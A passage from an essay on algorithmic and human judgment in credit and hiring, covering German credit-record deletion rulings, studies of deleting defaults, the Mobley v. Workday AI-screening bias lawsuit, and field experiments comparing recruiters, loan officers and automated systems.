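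The usual defense of this difference is that a discharge, unlike the late payment of a bill, is meant to give people a fresh start. Getting a discharge also means going through insolvency proceedings, which are a heavy burden. But a lender will treat both entries as warnings, and the person who paid the debt may feel penalized for being honest.

The higher regional court in Munich gave another reason for keeping such records. It held in OLG München (2025) that an old default still significantly raises the risk of a new one three years after the person has paid. A Nuremberg ruling, *Dreijährige Speicherfrist einer Zahlungsstörung als angemessener Ausgleich widerstreitender Interessen* (2025), states that keeping the record can also protect people from taking on too much debt. If the Munich judges are right about the risk, even the three-year limit is somewhat merciful, because it makes lenders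 ignore a fact that would still help them.

The Federal Court of Justice also allowed people to ask for earlier deletion if special circumstances give them an interest in it that is well above average. This exception resembles a hardship clause, and OLG München's *Löschung der Eintragung eines Schuldners im Verzeichnis einer Wirtschaftsauskunftei* (2026) shows how narrow it can be. A man who had paid off a debt from October 2017 in September 2023 said the entry was making it hard for him to get a car loan. The judges replied that this was a normal consequence of an entry, not an exceptional burden. They confirmed the result that February in OLG München (2026). If kept for three years after the payment, the record would have lasted until September 2026, almost nine years after the debt arose.

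The judges had a point, because an exception for everyone who has trouble borrowing would abolish the rule. But trouble borrowing is the main harm a bad credit record does. If it doesn't count as grounds for an exception, the clause can help only people who have some other hardship as well and know they can ask.

### What happens when lenders forget

SCHUFA argues that without these records lenders would make fewer loans and charge higher interest rates, heise reports. SCHUFA sells credit information, so it has a reason to say this, but economists have tested the claim in countries where the law made credit bureaus delete records.

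In *What Happens When Information Leaves a Market?*, David Musto (2004) studied the American rule that credit bureaus must remove a bankruptcy from a person's record after ten years. The removal substantially raised former bankrupts' credit scores, especially for those who had already been more creditworthy. They obtained more bank cards and higher total limits. Later, however, their scores fell and they defaulted more often than their full records would have predicted at the start.

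*Bad Credit, No Problem?* (Dobbie, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2020) looked at jobs as well as loans. Because bankruptcies disappear from credit reports at different times for different people, the researchers could compare people whose bankruptcy had just been removed with similar people whose bankruptcy still showed. Credit limits and borrowing rose considerably after the removal, but employment and earnings hardly changed. They found that a bankruptcy no longer on the report still predicted trouble with credit but did not predict how well someone would do a job. Employers who reject people for a past bankruptcy are therefore using a fact that seems irrelevant to the work.

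In Sweden, deleting records of missed payments sooner did affect employment. *The Labor Market Effects of Credit Market Information* (Bos, Breza and Liberman, 2018) studies a change in how credit bureaus applied their three-year limit on keeping these records. The bureaus used to wait until the end of the calendar year to delete a record, but switched to deleting it after exactly three years. Someone who had missed a payment early in the year therefore lost the mark months sooner. The paper estimates that an additional year with a bad record reduced employment by 3 percentage points and yearly earnings by about $1,000. The loss of credit was only a quarter as large.

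The Swedish and American results may differ because the Swedish records were more recent, or because employers in the two countries use credit reports differently. The Swedish study also found that much of the harm from a bad record fell on the most creditworthy of the past defaulters. Deleting these people's records was closer to equity than to mercy, because they resemble the 30 loan applicants whose risk was lower than their score suggested.

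None of these three studies measured what forgetting costs people who have always paid. To see how it could hurt them, return to the bank that earns 10 when a borrower repays and loses 60 when one defaults, and that breaks even at a risk of about 14 percent. Suppose that it cannot tell past defaulters from other applicants once the bureau has deleted their records. The figures are invented:

| | Wealthier area | Poorer area |
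|---|---|---|
| People who have never defaulted | 900, with a risk of 8% | 300, with a risk of 10% |
| Past defaulters | 100, with a risk of 30% | 100, with a risk of 30% |
| Loans before deletion | 900 | 300 |
| Average risk after deletion | 10.2% | 15% |
| Loans after deletion | 1,000 | 0 |

In the wealthier area, all 100 past defaulters get a loan. The bank expects to lose 11 on each of them, or 1,100 in total, and could recover this by charging the other 900 borrowers about 1.2 more each. In the poorer area, the average risk is too high, so the bank refuses everyone. The past defaulters gain nothing, and 300 people who have never missed a payment lose their loans. The bank could raise its prices instead, but then those 300 people would pay for the past defaulters' risk.

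Chile did something like this in 2012, when a new law made credit bureaus stop reporting the defaults of 2.8 million people, or 21 percent of all adults. In *The Equilibrium Effects of Information Deletion*, Liberman, Neilson and colleagues (2018) combined the deleted records with data on every bank borrower in the country. They used machine learning to estimate how the deletion changed lenders' predictions of each person's risk, then compared how borrowing changed for people whose predicted risk rose and for those whose predicted risk fell.

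The predicted risk fell most for poorer people with a short borrowing history who had defaulted, and rose most for similar people who had not. The first group borrowed 11.8 percent more after the deletion, and the second borrowed 6.4 percent less. Total borrowing fell by 3.5 percent. The researchers' economic model suggests that the deletion did more harm than good overall under several assumptions about how banks set prices.

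SCHUFA's warning therefore has some support, at least where a law deletes many records at once. But Chile's experience is weaker evidence about a permanent rule that removes a few old entries each month, because lenders know about such a rule in advance and can include its cost in their prices. A six-month limit on insolvency records also affects far fewer people than a law covering a fifth of all adults. Musto's results also suggest that less borrowing is not always bad for the borrower.

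### A second chance without a person

A deletion rule can give people much of what the critics want. SCHUFA deletes the record of a debt discharge after six months, so German lenders can no longer find it there and hold it against someone. The former debtor does not have to plead with a loan officer or win their favor. If Francis meant that the past should not deny people an opportunity to change, a credit bureau can meet that demand by deleting the record.

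The rule also makes it easier for banks to offer second chances. A bank that does this alone bears the full cost, while its competitors share the benefit. When a law hides the old record from all lenders, no bank puts itself at a disadvantage by lending to the borrower, who can then build a new record.

But the rule does not distinguish between people who have changed and people who have not. Someone who recovers from an illness after two months must wait as long as someone who is about to default again. The Munich plaintiff could not shorten his wait by showing that he needed a car loan. If he had evidence that he was now a safe borrower, he needed someone at the bank who would look at it and had the authority to approve the loan. The new Consumer Credit Directive could give borrowers access to such a person.

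Deleting old defaults also harms people who have no say. In Chile, poorer people who had paid their debts lost some of their access to credit, and most of them probably never knew why. People can at least ask an official who grants an exception whose money it will cost, but a deletion rule spreads the loss across so many people that nobody may ask. Legislators could reduce the harm by letting lenders see good payment records while hiding old defaults, though lenders might then infer from a missing record of good payments that someone had defaulted.

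Short limits seem easiest to justify for insolvency, where a court has already examined the person's affairs and the law provides for a new start. The 18-month period for a single, quickly settled bill is a sensible attempt to separate an oversight from a pattern of late payment. A longer period for more serious cases is defensible too, provided somebody can end it early for a person with good evidence of recovery. Experiments on lending can help show whether loan officers would use that power well enough to improve on a score.

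## Mobley v. Workday: one screening system, many employers

Credit bureaus let many lenders use the same record of a person's past. Hiring software may go further and let many employers use the same assessment of a job applicant. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a case in federal court in San Francisco, rejected applicants accuse Workday, a software company, of discriminating against them at hundreds of employers. The court has not yet decided whether they are right.

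### Derek Mobley's applications

Derek Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. He has a finance degree from Morehouse College, a historically Black college, and has worked in finance, IT support and customer service. He alleges that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs with companies that screened applicants through Workday, and been rejected every time. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) describes some of these applications. One was for a job at Hewlett Packard that he says had the same requirements as the work he was already doing there as a contractor. He sent another to Unum at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection by 1:50 a.m.

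Mobley sued in February 2023, claiming that Workday's tools discriminate by race, age and disability. His résumé named his college and his graduation year, 1995, from which software could infer his race and age. Some employers also required personality tests, and he says people with depression tend to do worse on them. Workday denies the claims. It told CNA that its technology considers only job qualifications and that it tests its products rigorously for harm to protected groups (*Workday must face California lawsuit over AI bias in job screening tools*).

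Mobley's 100 rejections are a reason to investigate, but they don't show that he did worse than similar applicants who were younger, white or not disabled. How unlikely they were depends on how selective the employers were. If each employer independently rejected 80 percent of applicants like Mobley, the chance of 100 rejections in a row would be about two in ten billion. If each rejected 98 percent, which is plausible for an opening that draws hundreds of applications, the chance would be 13 percent.

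### How the software screens applicants

The simplest filter is a knock-out question, such as whether an applicant holds a nursing license. The employer writes the question and decides which answers are unacceptable, and the software rejects anyone who gives one of those answers.

A match score is less transparent. Workday's Candidate Skills Match picks out the skills in a job posting and an application, compares them, and reports the match to the employer as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Spotlight, a tool from HiredScore, which Workday acquired, also measures how well an application fits an opening. A third tool, Fetch, searches an employer's past applicants for people to suggest to recruiters. Some employers also use AI to conduct interviews, but Mobley's case is about the screening that comes before them.

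Employers can use scores to rank applicants without formally rejecting anyone. Suppose 400 people apply for a job and the recruiter has time to read 40 applications. If she starts with the highest scores, she will never read the application ranked 41st, although she would have read it if only 30 people had applied.

A rejection at 1:50 a.m. suggests that a computer sent it, but either a knock-out question written by Unum or a low score from Workday could have triggered it. The difference matters in this lawsuit because, under the court's rulings, Workday may be liable for its own scores but not for merely applying an employer's criteria.

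### Filters on a person's past

*Hidden Workers*, a 2021 study by researchers at Harvard Business School and the consulting firm Accenture, surveyed more than 2,250 executives in the United States, Britain and Germany about people whom employers overlook. About half of the companies filtered out applicants with an employment gap of more than six months. Some 88 percent of the employers agreed that their screening rejected qualified candidates for highly skilled jobs for not matching the exact criteria in the job description. The study shows how common such filters were before employers had today's language models.

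A filter that screens out applicants with an employment gap of more than six months treats a woman who spent eight months having cancer treatment, a man who cared for his dying mother and someone who was in prison in the same way, and gives none of them a chance to explain. A yes-or-no question about criminal convictions is just as crude, because it does not distinguish a theft 20 years ago from a fraud last year. Some American states and cities make employers wait until later in the hiring process to ask it. Employers could soften these filters without involving a person in every case. They could, for example, ignore convictions older than seven years or ask applicants to explain a gap, though asking would help only if a person or a more capable system read the explanations.

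The plaintiffs in *Mobley* allege that screening tools can pick up medical leave, or "patterns consistent with treatment and recovery", and screen people out on that basis. This would be harder to detect than a fixed rule about gaps. They made the allegation after Judge Rita Lin dismissed a disability claim by a plaintiff with cancer and asthma in March 2026. Lin dismissed the claim because the complaint did not explain how screening tools could have detected those conditions, according to Bussing, in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*. Maatman, Brown and Underwood (2026), in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, report that Lin let the new version proceed in June.

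Lin has not found that Workday's tools do this. But the company's answer that it looks only at qualifications does not settle the matter, because software could count continuous employment as a qualification. If a system learned from past hiring that people with gaps in employment rarely got jobs, it might mark them down even though nobody had written a rule about gaps. Employers might never discover such a penalty, and so never remove it as they could a knock-out question.

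### Whether a software supplier can be liable

American laws against employment discrimination apply to employers and to "any agent" of an employer. Workday argued that it was neither. Lin dismissed Mobley's first complaint in January 2024 because it did not support his claim that these laws covered Workday, but she let him try again. That July, she ruled that his new complaint made a plausible case that Workday was its customers' agent, because those customers had allegedly given its software the traditional job of rejecting or advancing applicants.

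She contrasted Workday with the maker of a spreadsheet, who takes no part in the decision when an employer uses it to sort applicants by date of birth and discard everyone over 40. Workday's software, as Mobley described it, participated in hiring decisions by recommending some applicants and rejecting others.

Lin also asked Workday's lawyer to imagine a supplier that secretly built a tool to screen out everyone who had attended a historically Black college. The lawyer acknowledged that nobody could sue the employers for intentional discrimination unless they knew about this. Lin pointed out that if the supplier were not liable either, it seemed nobody would be. The European court in the SCHUFA case worried about a similar gap.

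The ruling was only a partial victory for Mobley. Lin rejected his argument that Workday was an employment agency, because it did not find workers for employers, and she dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination, because he had alleged no facts suggesting that Workday meant to discriminate. She let him proceed with claims of disparate impact, meaning that a practice puts a protected group at a disadvantage even if nobody intends it to. At this stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so Lin did not decide what the software does. Workday still says that its customers "maintain full control of their hiring process", according to a spokesperson quoted in ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’*.

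### From one applicant to more than 15,000

In May 2025, Lin allowed the age claim to proceed provisionally as a collective action, which people with similar claims can choose to join. *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) covers people aged 40 or over who have applied through Workday since 24 September 2020. It includes only those whom Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened but did not recommend, and only if the result went to the employer or led to an automatic rejection.

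Workday objected that it did not recommend anyone, that employers could switch the features off, and that the group might include hundreds of millions of people. It said employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its platform in the period. Lin replied that a "low" skills match could count as a refusal to recommend, that people screened only by an employer's own criteria were not in the group, and that the number of people allegedly harmed was no reason not to notify them. In *Lawsuit claims discrimination by Workday’s hiring tech* (Duffy, 2025), a Workday spokesperson said the ruling was preliminary and relied "on allegations, not evidence".

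In July 2025, Lin added applicants assessed by HiredScore's features, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. Applicants had until 7 March 2026 to join. A court order that October confirmed that more than 15,000 had done so, according to Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026).

Workday lost most of the arguments it made in 2026. In March, Lin held that job applicants, not only employees, could bring disparate impact claims over age. *Workday Can't Get Quick Appeal In AI Bias Suit* (Morse, 2026) reports that by early July she had refused to let the company appeal that ruling immediately. In June, she allowed people who lived and applied for jobs outside California to bring claims under California law, because Workday had allegedly designed and run the tools from its headquarters there. She dismissed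 a claim about Asian American applicants, but only because the plaintiffs had not followed the procedure for adding it.

In September, the plaintiffs asked for a class action, which would cover affected applicants without requiring each of them to join. According to Hoff (2026), in *Workers Look To Lock In Sweeping Workday AI Bias Class*, they argued that the case was too expensive and complex for people to sue individually. Lawyers on *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, a podcast from the law firm Duane Morris, said the request included expert findings that the rejection rate for Black applicants was more than 18 standard deviations from what one would expect if race made no difference. For women, the figure was reportedly more than 15.

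A gap of that many standard deviations is almost certainly not due to chance, but the difference in rejection rates could still be small. If a million applications from one group had a rejection rate of 80 percent and a million from another had 81 percent, the difference would be about 18 standard deviations. The figure also doesn't show whether the software, the employers or differences between the applicants caused the gap.

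On 10 November 2026, Workday opposed the class action and asked Lin to break up the age collective. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), from a little-known news site, gives the fullest account of its filings. Workday argues that there is no evidence its AI assessed most of the 15,000 people who joined the collective. It adds that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyze age, because the data did not include it, and gave no opinion on what caused the disparities. In their declarations, the plaintiffs reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had turned on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not.

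That last point could be damaging, because the software can't have caused rejections at companies that didn't use it. But most job applications end in rejection or silence anyway, so it is more useful to compare the rates at companies that used the software with the rates at companies that didn't. Lin is due to hear both motions on 9 March 2027. If she breaks up the collective, its members could still sue individually, though probably few could afford to.

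### When ten employers give the same answer

Suppose someone applies to ten employers, each of which rejects 80 percent of applicants. If the employers decide independently, the chance that all ten reject her is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11 percent. If all ten use one system that gives each of them the same answer about her, the chance is 80 percent.

| Employers sharing one system | Chance that all ten reject her |
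|---|---|
| None | 11% |
| Two | 13% |
| Five | 26% |
| All ten | 80% |

In every row, applicants average two successes in ten applications. Sharing a system changes how those successes are distributed among applicants. In the last row, one applicant in five succeeds everywhere and the other four succeed nowhere.

The last row overstates what Workday could do, since a skills match that is "low" for a nursing job may be "strong" for an accounting job. If Workday's count is right, fewer than one in five of the employers in the plaintiffs' declarations had switched on a disputed feature, so the row with two employers is the closest match. The figures would be worse if the other employers used rival products that made the same mistakes.

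In *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022), the philosopher Kathleen Creel and the law professor Deborah Hellman explain why such a pattern might be wrong even if it harms no protected group. They argue that one employer's arbitrary decision is usually not a serious moral wrong. A manager who throws out every résumé in an unusual font is being foolish, but the applicants can try elsewhere. If many employers use the same algorithm, or different algorithms built from the same data, one arbitrary feature can shut a person out of a large part of the job market. Exclusion on that scale needs a good justification, and an arbitrary feature cannot provide one. Their argument does not apply to someone every hospital rejects for lacking a nursing license, because the hospitals have a good reason.

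Creel and Hellman suggest adding some randomness so that the same people aren't rejected everywhere. If each of the ten employers interviewed one in ten of the people the shared system rejected, chosen at random, an applicant's chance of being rejected by all ten would fall from 80 to 28 percent. Each employer would hold eight extra interviews for every 100 applicants. Like the bank's lottery for merciful loans, this would help people without anyone having to judge who deserved it.

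Employers can also lose by sharing a system, even one that is more accurate than their recruiters. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan proved this with a mathematical model in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021). In a simplified version with invented numbers, two employers each have one job to fill, and one applicant is much better than the rest. A recruiter recognizes her 60 percent of the time, and the software does 80 percent of the time. A coin toss decides which employer chooses first.

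| What the employers use | Chance that either hires her | Chance for each employer |
|---|---|---|
| Their own recruiters | 84% | 42% |
| One uses software, the other a recruiter | 92% | 56% with software, 36% with a recruiter |
| The same software | 80% | 40% |

Two recruiters both miss her only 16 percent of the time (0.4 × 0.4), but shared software misses her for both employers 20 percent of the time. Each employer still does better with the software whatever the other does, because 56 is more than 42 (if the other uses a recruiter) and 40 is more than 36 (if the other uses the software). So both buy it and end up worse off than if neither had. If the software recognized her 90 percent of the time, sharing it would be better than relying on two recruiters.

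Buying from different suppliers may not solve the problem. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models on general test questions and on a résumé-screening task. On one set of questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. If models chose independently among three equally tempting wrong answers, they would agree a third of the time. More accurate models tended to make more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. The researchers tested the models themselves, not the products that employers buy, which may combine a model with other rules.

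### Whether recruiters are more independent

Human recruiters can have the same prejudice without using the same software. If ten recruiters each reject 95 percent of older applicants, an older applicant has a 60 percent chance of being rejected by all ten, even though no recruiter knows what the others have decided. The 11 percent in the first table applies only if recruiters share no such prejudice.

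Still, one more lenient recruiter can make a large difference. If nine of the ten reject 95 percent of older applicants and the tenth rejects half, the chance of ten rejections falls from 60 to 32 percent. Inconsistency between decision-makers is usually a fault, but it may be the best hope of a job for someone most employers would turn away. When employers share a system, leniency has to come from the people who design or configure it, or from a recruiter willing to look past its ranking.

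The strongest argument for a shared system is that it is easier to audit and correct. Nobody could question thousands of recruiters about millions of rejections, and many recruiters would not know their own biases. A system that grades every applicant leaves records that experts can compare by race or sex, and a correction can reach every employer that uses the system. The plaintiffs in *Mobley* could calculate disparities only because such records existed.

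Getting those records has been slow. Workday's contracts bar it from looking at applicants' confidential data without a court order, and more than three years after Mobley sued, the available data still did not include age. An audit that depends on someone suing will come too late for most applicants.

Workday argues that each customer configures the tools differently and makes its own decisions. If so, the case against shared systems is weaker, because the same mistake is less likely to affect an applicant at several employers. But the case for them is also weaker, because no single audit could establish that applicants were being treated fairly, and a correction at Workday might leave many employers' filters unchanged.

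## Experiments comparing people and systems in hiring and lending

Psychologists were comparing human experts with statistical rules long before employers bought screening software. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl collected about 20 studies in which both made the same kind of forecast, such as whether a student would get good grades or a prisoner would break parole. In all but one, the rule did about as well as the experts or better.

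William Grove and colleagues repeated the comparison between experts and rules with 136 studies in *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000). On average, the rules were about 10 percent more accurate. Depending on the analysis, the rules were clearly better in 33 to 47 percent of the studies and the experts in 6 to 16 percent. In the rest, the two were about equally accurate. The experts did relatively worse when their evidence included an interview, which weakens the view that a rejected applicant mainly needs a chance to talk to someone.

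### The broken leg

Meehl also described when to ignore the rule. In his example, an equation gives a 90 percent chance that a certain professor will go to the movies tonight, but the professor has just broken his leg. The equation leaves out broken legs because they are so rare, and no sensible person who knew about the injury would still rely on it. Mary Louis's 16 years of rent payments may have been a similar case, since they were strong evidence that her score probably left out.

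In *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989), Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl warned that experts who are free to make exceptions tend to see too many of them. In an invented example, a rule makes 1,000 yes-or-no predictions and gets 800 right. Ten of its 200 mistakes are real broken legs, and an expert spots all ten:

| What the expert does | Predictions overridden | Predictions right |
|---|---|---|
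| Follows the rule every time | 0 | 800 |
| Overrides only the ten real exceptions | 10 | 810 |
| Also sees 40 exceptions that are not there | 50 | 786 |

In the last row, the rule was right about 32 of the 40 extra cases, so by overriding it the expert adds 32 mistakes and fixes only eight. That loss is larger than the gain from the ten real exceptions. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, overriding yes-or-no predictions helps only when more than half the overrides are right.

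### Noise

Unlike a fixed rule, people often reach different answers from the same facts. In *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein describe an insurance company that asked its underwriters, the employees who set premiums, to price the same cases separately. Executives expected two underwriters to differ by about 10 percent. The typical difference was 55 percent, which is the gap between quotes of $9,500 and $16,700.

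Kahneman and his co-authors call this unwanted variation noise. They distinguish it from bias, which pushes decisions in the same direction on average. If the right premium in that case is $12,100, one quote is $2,600 too low and the other is $4,600 too high. The average of the squared errors is 13.96 million. Bias accounts for 1 million of this, because the average quote is $1,000 too high. The other 12.96 million is noise, because each quote is $3,600 away from the average. A rule that always charged the average, $13,100, would still be biased but would eliminate 93 percent of the squared error.

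Eliminating noise makes some people worse off, such as the customer who would have paid $9,500 and now pays $13,100. But that customer was only lucky in which underwriter they got, and nobody had decided to treat them leniently.

### The missing evidence about refusals

The selection problem makes it hard to compare the decisions of people and systems in lending and hiring. A bank never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, and an employer never learns how well the applicants it rejected would have done the job.

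Suppose 200 people with the same score apply for a loan. A loan officer approves 100 of them, and ten default. Whether the officer's judgement was any good depends on the other 100:

| How many of the 100 refused would have defaulted | What the officer's judgement achieved |
|---|---|
| 30 | It picked out the safer borrowers |
| 10 | Nothing, since a coin toss would have done as well |
| 5 | It picked out the riskier borrowers |

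The bank's records look the same in all three cases.

Researchers can compare the total profit or the number of successful hires from a person and a system if they assign applications to each at random, because the two groups of applicants will then be similar. Comparing default rates alone can still mislead. If a loan officer approves 70 of 100 applicants and seven default, while a system approves 40 of a similar 100 and two default, the system's default rate is 5 percent and the officer's is 10 percent, but the system made only 38 good loans compared with the officer's 63.

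Researchers can also compare strict and lenient decision-makers who receive similar cases. Suppose a strict recruiter hires eight of 100 applicants, and six of them stay for a month. A lenient recruiter hires 12 of 100 similar applicants, and nine stay. The lenient recruiter made four more hires and three more people stayed, the same proportion as among the strict recruiter's hires. The strict recruiter is probably turning away people who would do just as well.

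The most direct remedy is to accept a few applicants at random from among those the system would refuse, and see how they do. Creel and Hellman propose random interviews to stop one system from shutting people out everywhere, and these could also provide some of this evidence.

Careless leniency is easier to detect than careless harshness because of the selection problem, in which decision-makers see outcomes only for the people they accept. A landlord sees when a tenant fails to pay rent, but never sees that a rejected applicant would have paid.

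### Managers who overruled a job test

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. Managers could still hire people against the test's recommendation. The researchers measured job tenure, or how long each new worker stayed, which matters to these firms because turnover is costly and new workers spend a substantial part of their time there in paid training.

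People hired with the test stayed about 15 percent longer than people hired without it. Among managers with similar pools of applicants, those who appeared to overrule more of the test's recommendations hired people who left sooner. Hoffman and colleagues conclude that managers often overrule a test because they are biased or judge people badly, rather than because they know something useful.

Managers were not randomly assigned to overrule the test, so this is weaker evidence than an experiment would provide. The finding also describes managers' hires on average, so some overrides may have been right, and it doesn't show that a firm should forbid all of them.

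Tenure measures how well a hire turned out for the firm. A manager who hires a man because he badly needs a job will appear in this data to have poor judgement. If the man leaves after four months, the firm has lost part of what it spent training him, but he has had four months' pay and has some recent experience to show the next employer.

### An AI interviewer and a human decision

The largest recent experiment in hiring tested the use of software to interview applicants. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) worked with a recruitment company that received about 70,000 applications for customer service jobs in the Philippines. An AI voice agent, a language model that can hold a spoken conversation, interviewed some applicants by telephone, and human recruiters interviewed others. In every case a recruiter decided whether to offer the job.

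The experiment therefore tested interviewing. The AI did not choose anyone, so the results cannot show whether software would choose better workers than recruiters do. There is still little evidence on that question. In *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, Zhao and Wei (2026) reviewed 40 works on AI in recruitment and found none that established that a system could safely make the final decision. They do not claim that their selection represents the whole field.

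An earlier version of the interview paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2025), describes the design. Of 67,056 eligible applications, a random 60 percent went to the AI interviewer and 20 percent to a human one. The remaining 20 percent came from people who could choose between the two. Both interviewers followed the same guide of up to 14 topics and could ask follow-up questions. The AI told applicants at the start that it was an AI and that a person would make the decision. Applicants then took a test of language and analytical skills, and a recruiter reviewed the recording, the transcript and the test results.

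| Out of every 1,000 applicants | Human interviewer | AI interviewer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received a job offer | 87 | 97 | 12% more |
| Started the job | 56 | 66 | 18% more |
| Were still employed a month later | 46 | 54 | 17% more |

The company's recruiters had not expected this. When the researchers asked them to predict the results, 61 percent thought the AI's interviews would be worse, and only 15 percent thought they would lead to more offers.

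One explanation is that the AI collected more useful information. Half of its interviews covered at least ten topics, compared with a quarter of the human ones. Human recruiters were much more likely to end an interview early because the applicant did not meet a requirement. Jabarian and Henkel argue that the AI's main advantage is consistency. It reduces the noise that comes from many interviewers working in different ways, while still responding to what each applicant says.

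Another explanation is that recruiters were more lenient when they had not done the interview. They knew who had conducted each one, and they gave the AI's interviews slightly higher scores, an average of 2.01 out of 3 compared with 1.90, entirely because they gave fewer people the lowest score. But if the recruiters had simply lowered their standards, we would expect the extra workers to have done worse. In both groups, 82 percent of people who started the job were still there a month later, and the 2026 version of the paper finds no decline in productivity. Some applicants who would have been good employees probably missed out on the job after a human interview.

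In the paper, people who accepted an offer were 6 percent more likely to start the job and stay for a month if the AI had interviewed them. This figure includes people who never started, though it is often read as covering only those who did, as in Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* The gain came from more people getting offers and turning up for the job. Speed may have helped too, because the AI could call applicants straight away, and many were applying to rival companies at the same time.

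Recruiters still differed in how often they made offers when the AI conducted the interviews. Those who made many offers after human interviews also made many after AI interviews, with a correlation of 0.87. Some of this variation reflects differences between recruitment sites and jobs, but an applicant's chances may still have depended on which recruiter read the transcript.

Among applicants who had a choice, 78 percent picked the AI. The share was 82 percent for remote interviews and 69 percent for people who came to a recruitment center. Convenience was probably a large part of the reason, since the AI was available at any time. The procedure may also have nudged people towards it, because the AI called anyone who did not answer the invitation, explained how it worked and asked them to choose. People who chose the AI scored somewhat lower on the tests than those who chose a human. They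 may have expected a recruiter to be harder on them, but the experiment does not establish their reasons.

The applicants' choice is weak evidence of whether they would want software to decide, because they knew a person would make the decision. About 5 percent of the AI's interviews ended because the applicant was unwilling even to talk to it, and another 7 percent failed for technical reasons.

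The researchers also surveyed applicants, and 3.3 percent of those in the AI group said they had felt discriminated against because of their gender, compared with 6 percent in the human group. Only 14 percent of recipients completed the survey, and the result depends on 62 reports of discrimination in the AI group and 22 in the human group. The survey did not measure whether recruiters treated men and women differently when they made offers. Applicants rated the two kinds of interview about equally fair but found the AI's less natural.

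Call centers have high turnover and hire almost continuously for jobs with similar requirements, so the results may not apply to other kinds of work. Jabarian thinks today's voice AI is best suited to structured jobs with many applicants. After the experiment, he became an unpaid adviser to the recruitment company, which had supplied the data but had no role in the analysis.

The company had AI interview applicants and recruiters decide whom to hire, the reverse of Coglianese's suggestion that software might make a decision while a person listened. According to the experiment's registered plan (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025, *Voice AI and Job Interviews*), the interview script included questions about gaps in employment. This division of work matters for the argument about mercy because an applicant whom a six-month filter would have rejected could explain the gap to the AI, and a recruiter with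 the authority to make an offer could read the explanation.

### What lenders know that a model does not

An experiment on lending found that human judgement could improve on a model, though only for certain borrowers. Costello, Down and Mehta (2019), in *Machine + Man*, studied 428 companies that sell goods to other businesses on credit. A credit information company gave each company a score and a recommended credit limit for every customer, based on a model that predicted late payment. The researchers gave a random half of the companies a slider to raise or lower the recommendation to reflect their "expertise and private information". The other half saw only the model's recommendation and had less room to depart from it.

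The researchers then measured how promptly customers paid and how their credit scores changed, weighting customers by how much credit they had received. Both measures improved more for the companies with the slider. But the improvement in credit risk came only from private businesses with no public financial statements or social media accounts. A supplier who has dealt with such a business for years may know things about it that no database contains. For the other customers, the slider made no detectable difference to credit risk.

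Where several suppliers were competing for the same customer, companies with the slider took on worse risks, but their future sales orders increased more. They may have been accepting some late payments to win business. A model trained only to predict late payment cannot account for sales, so an override can be sensible even if it looks like a mistake when judged on late payment alone.

The companies used the slider to raise customers' limits as well as lower them, and the increases tended to be much larger than the cuts. This was probably commercial optimism and not mercy, but it shows that people can use discretion to be generous as well as to refuse. Costello and colleagues caution that the experiment did not test people against a machine, since every company in it had the model's advice. Costello served on the credit information company's advisory board.

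*Rise of the Machines* directly compared human underwriters with an algorithm in a randomized experiment on car loans. Slides of the same title describe the lender as one of the ten largest in the business. Loans that the algorithm approved earned 10.2 percent more profit than loans that the underwriters approved, and had a 6.8 percent lower default rate. The underwriters did about as well as the algorithm on simple, low-risk loans but much worse on riskier and more complicated ones, while the algorithm's performance stayed fairly steady. The gap was wider where an underwriter's own interests were more likely to conflict with the lender's.

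Human judgement helped with difficult borrowers in one experiment and hurt in the other, most likely because the borrowers were difficult in different ways. The suppliers could add facts about businesses on which the model had little data. An underwriter with a complicated car loan application had more facts to weigh than with a simple one, but probably much the same facts as the algorithm. People often want to give the hardest cases to a human, but a case can be complicated without the human knowing anything important that the algorithm doesn't.

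In *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues study what loan officers contribute once a model is in use at a company in Zhejiang, China, that lends to small businesses. According to *The value of Man in AI and Man*, a set of slides about the paper, loan officers made the decisions alone from 2016 to 2020. An AI model then decided alone until mid-2023, and since then officers have made the final decision after the model has processed the application. Comparing these periods would be risky, because businesses that borrowed in 2018 faced a very different economy from those that borrowed during the pandemic. But the officers also left written comments, which show what kind of information they added. *Discussion*, a set of slides responding to the paper, reports that the comments covered business prospects, family support, referrals, and explanations for lawsuits or cash-flow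 problems.

An applicant's explanation for a lawsuit could well be a "broken leg", a decisive fact that the model doesn't take into account. It could also be a convincing story from someone who won't repay. Only later repayments can show how often loan officers tell the two apart.

How a lender asks its staff to use a model's advice may also matter. ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) describes a field experiment by Tian Lu, a professor at Arizona State University, on loan officers who received recommendations from an AI system. The officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when they were encouraged to evaluate the advice critically than when they accepted it automatically. In some cases, disagreeing with the system led to better results for both the lender and the borrower, and an officer who never questions the model will miss those exceptions. This is a university's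 report on its own researcher's work, but it fits the other evidence.

### Automation and loans to Black-owned businesses

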